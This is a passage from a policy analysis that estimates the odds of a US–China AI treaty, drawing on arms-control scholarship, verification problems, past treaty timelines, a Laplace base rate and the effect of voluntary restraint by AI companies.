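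The political scientist James Fearon gives another reason to think the advantage from AGI is smaller than it looks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not make a nuclear first strike safe or produce a perfect missile defence. A country that fell behind would keep its nuclear deterrent, so it would lose less by accepting restraint. But leaders who accepted Fearon's view would also have less reason for alarm, so it could lower the first factor while raising the second.

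The case for a low estimate is that each side may prefer to try to win rather than accept limits. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes in US export controls. A US official who accepts this could reasonably expect to gain more from closing the loopholes than from a cap that binds both countries.

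*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the fear of losing ground by proposing a conditional treaty, under which the United States and China would agree on restrictions and on the danger levels that trigger them. Neither country would have to regulate alone, and common rules on computing power would replace one-sided controls. But the two sides would still have to agree on how to tell when a model had become dangerous, and each would have reason to favor a test that the other's models would trigger first.

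US officials have also been inconsistent about what they want. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the US government's shift during 2025 from governing AI towards deregulating it. American and Chinese researchers kept meeting, and in March 2026 a US group met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare domestic rules for frontier AI. Such contacts could make negotiations easier, but the researchers can't commit their governments.

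Experts also disagree about the purpose of the official dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants it to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects to treating a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation. If the two governments follow Brookings's advice, the dialogue could succeed in reducing risk without producing any limit on AI.

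A long forecast should also allow for the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to change. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller notes that many people predict breathtaking technological change while assuming that relations between the two will stay as they are. He writes that both countries will have new leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before AGI. This is a reason for a wider range of forecasts for 2040 than for 2030, though it doesn't show that new leaders would be friendlier.

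The TikTok forecasts are the only ones that link rivalry directly to a treaty. They differ fivefold in the expected direction, but they come from 11 people, none of whom left a comment. These forecasters may also have seen a forced sale as evidence more about the president than about rivalry in general.

### Whether inspectors could verify a limit

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, both arms-control scholars, give the most developed argument for a low third factor. Their chapter for Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, and both countries use the technology throughout their economies and armed forces. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell military from civilian AI would also learn commercial and military secrets.

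Nuclear inspections avoid much of this problem. Inspectors who visit a power plant learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or conventional war plans, so states could accept inspections because the security risk was tolerable. Vaynman and Volpe think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would keep military systems recognisable through measures such as separate hardware or digital watermarks. Policy choices had this effect on rockets. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. A forecaster persuaded by this argument could think common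 standards for military AI quite likely and a compute cap almost impossible.

The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids part of the objection because its cap covers every large training run, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military or civilian. They could count chips, measure power consumption and check how much computation a data centre had performed. The problem of secrets inside the data centres would remain, and counting chips would not reveal a small team doing banned research on algorithms. In his talk, Scher says earlier agreements contain measures like those in the draft, but he doesn't claim applying them to AI would be easy.

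Compliance depends on domestic institutions as well as inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, argues that Chinese regulators often lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It cites selective and uneven "campaign-style" enforcement of AI rules. The essay still considers compliance possible, because regulators can be competent and transparent without being independent, and China's leaders could order strict compliance if they wanted the treaty to last. Foreign governments would then have to judge whether those leaders' interests might change.

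No known treaty forecast compares the odds with and without good verification technology. Better verification could plausibly make a treaty more likely. Some national-security practitioners cited enforcement as a reason to doubt arms control on AI weapons, but they were explaining what they supported, not forecasting. In the invented example, if better inspections raised the third factor from 0.4 to 0.6, the low estimate would rise only from 3% to 4.5%, because it assumes that alarm and willingness are unlikely.

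### How often and how fast governments conclude treaties

Past treaties provide a check on all three factors together, because each treaty required enough concern, willing governments and acceptable terms. The best-known agreements between Washington and Moscow took from under a year to more than nine years to negotiate.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | Years of talks | Entered into force |
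|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 | October 1972 |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6.6 | Never |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6.0 | June 1988 |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9.1 | December 1994 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 0.9 | February 2011 |

The median is six years. Only SALT I and New START would have met a three-year deadline, roughly the time from December 2026 to the start of 2030. New START built on decades of practice and replaced a treaty that was about to expire, so it is a poor model for a first agreement on AI.

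These cases make treaties look easier to reach than they are, because all five ended in a signed treaty. A base rate should also include talks that failed or never began. For example, governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without concluding a treaty.

Experience with AI so far suggests a slow start. The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks and met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The most significant was the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, which took a year and was not binding. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua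 University in Beijing, reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

Fear can speed up negotiations. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and the following July the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and they finished quickly by leaving out underground explosions, because they could not agree on inspections. China refused to join. The case supports a fairly high estimate for a narrow limit on AI after a crisis, and a much lower one for a broad limit that needs inspectors.

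A rough base rate for the United States and China is how often both have joined treaties that ban a class of weapons and require inspections. The last such treaty that both joined was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next year as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of years in which it happened and n is the number of years observed.

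There was no such treaty in the 29 years from 1998 to 2026, so the rule gives a chance of 1/31, or about 3%, for 2027. Starting one year earlier adds the convention to the count and nearly doubles the chance to 2/32, or about 6%. If the estimate is updated after each further year without a treaty, the total chance by the start of 2030 is 9% in the first case and 17% in the second. Moving the starting point by one year is therefore enough to cover most of the gap between a sceptical forecast and a fairly hopeful one.

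The calculation also covers any class of weapon, so a forecaster could give a lower estimate because an AI treaty is only one of the possibilities. A forecaster could also give a higher one because the two governments are now discussing AI at the highest level. Many treaty forecasters presumably consider history in some form, but none of the published treaty forecasts includes a base rate, so history's influence on them is plausible but unconfirmed.

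### Whether voluntary restraint replaces state action

If companies hold back dangerous models, governments could feel less need for a treaty, as some LEAP forecasters argued about national restrictions. The essay on US–China trade talks gives a reason to think this restraint could instead lead to a treaty. Its conditional treaty would work like leading developers' existing safety policies, which set out precautions for when their models reach certain abilities, so governments could turn a familiar practice into law. However, developers can weaken their own policies when competition increases, and they may resist a treaty that would remove that freedom.

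Voluntary restraint is also a weaker substitute for a treaty than for a national rule. If an American company withholds a model, American officials may decide they don't need to block it. But the company's decision doesn't stop a Chinese developer from releasing a similar model, and the more the company loses by withholding its own, the more reason it has to want foreign competitors under the same limit. A forecaster can therefore expect careful companies to delay national restrictions but make an international one more likely.

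The June 2026 directive against Anthropic shows that restraint and state action can occur together. The order covered only foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but a day later the company suspended access for everyone, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on both models within three weeks of the order.

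The reversal suggests that governments may not keep a limit in place for long. A treaty would require the US government to accept restrictions for years, and Chinese negotiators who saw Washington reverse course in under three weeks would have reason to ask for terms that are hard to undo.
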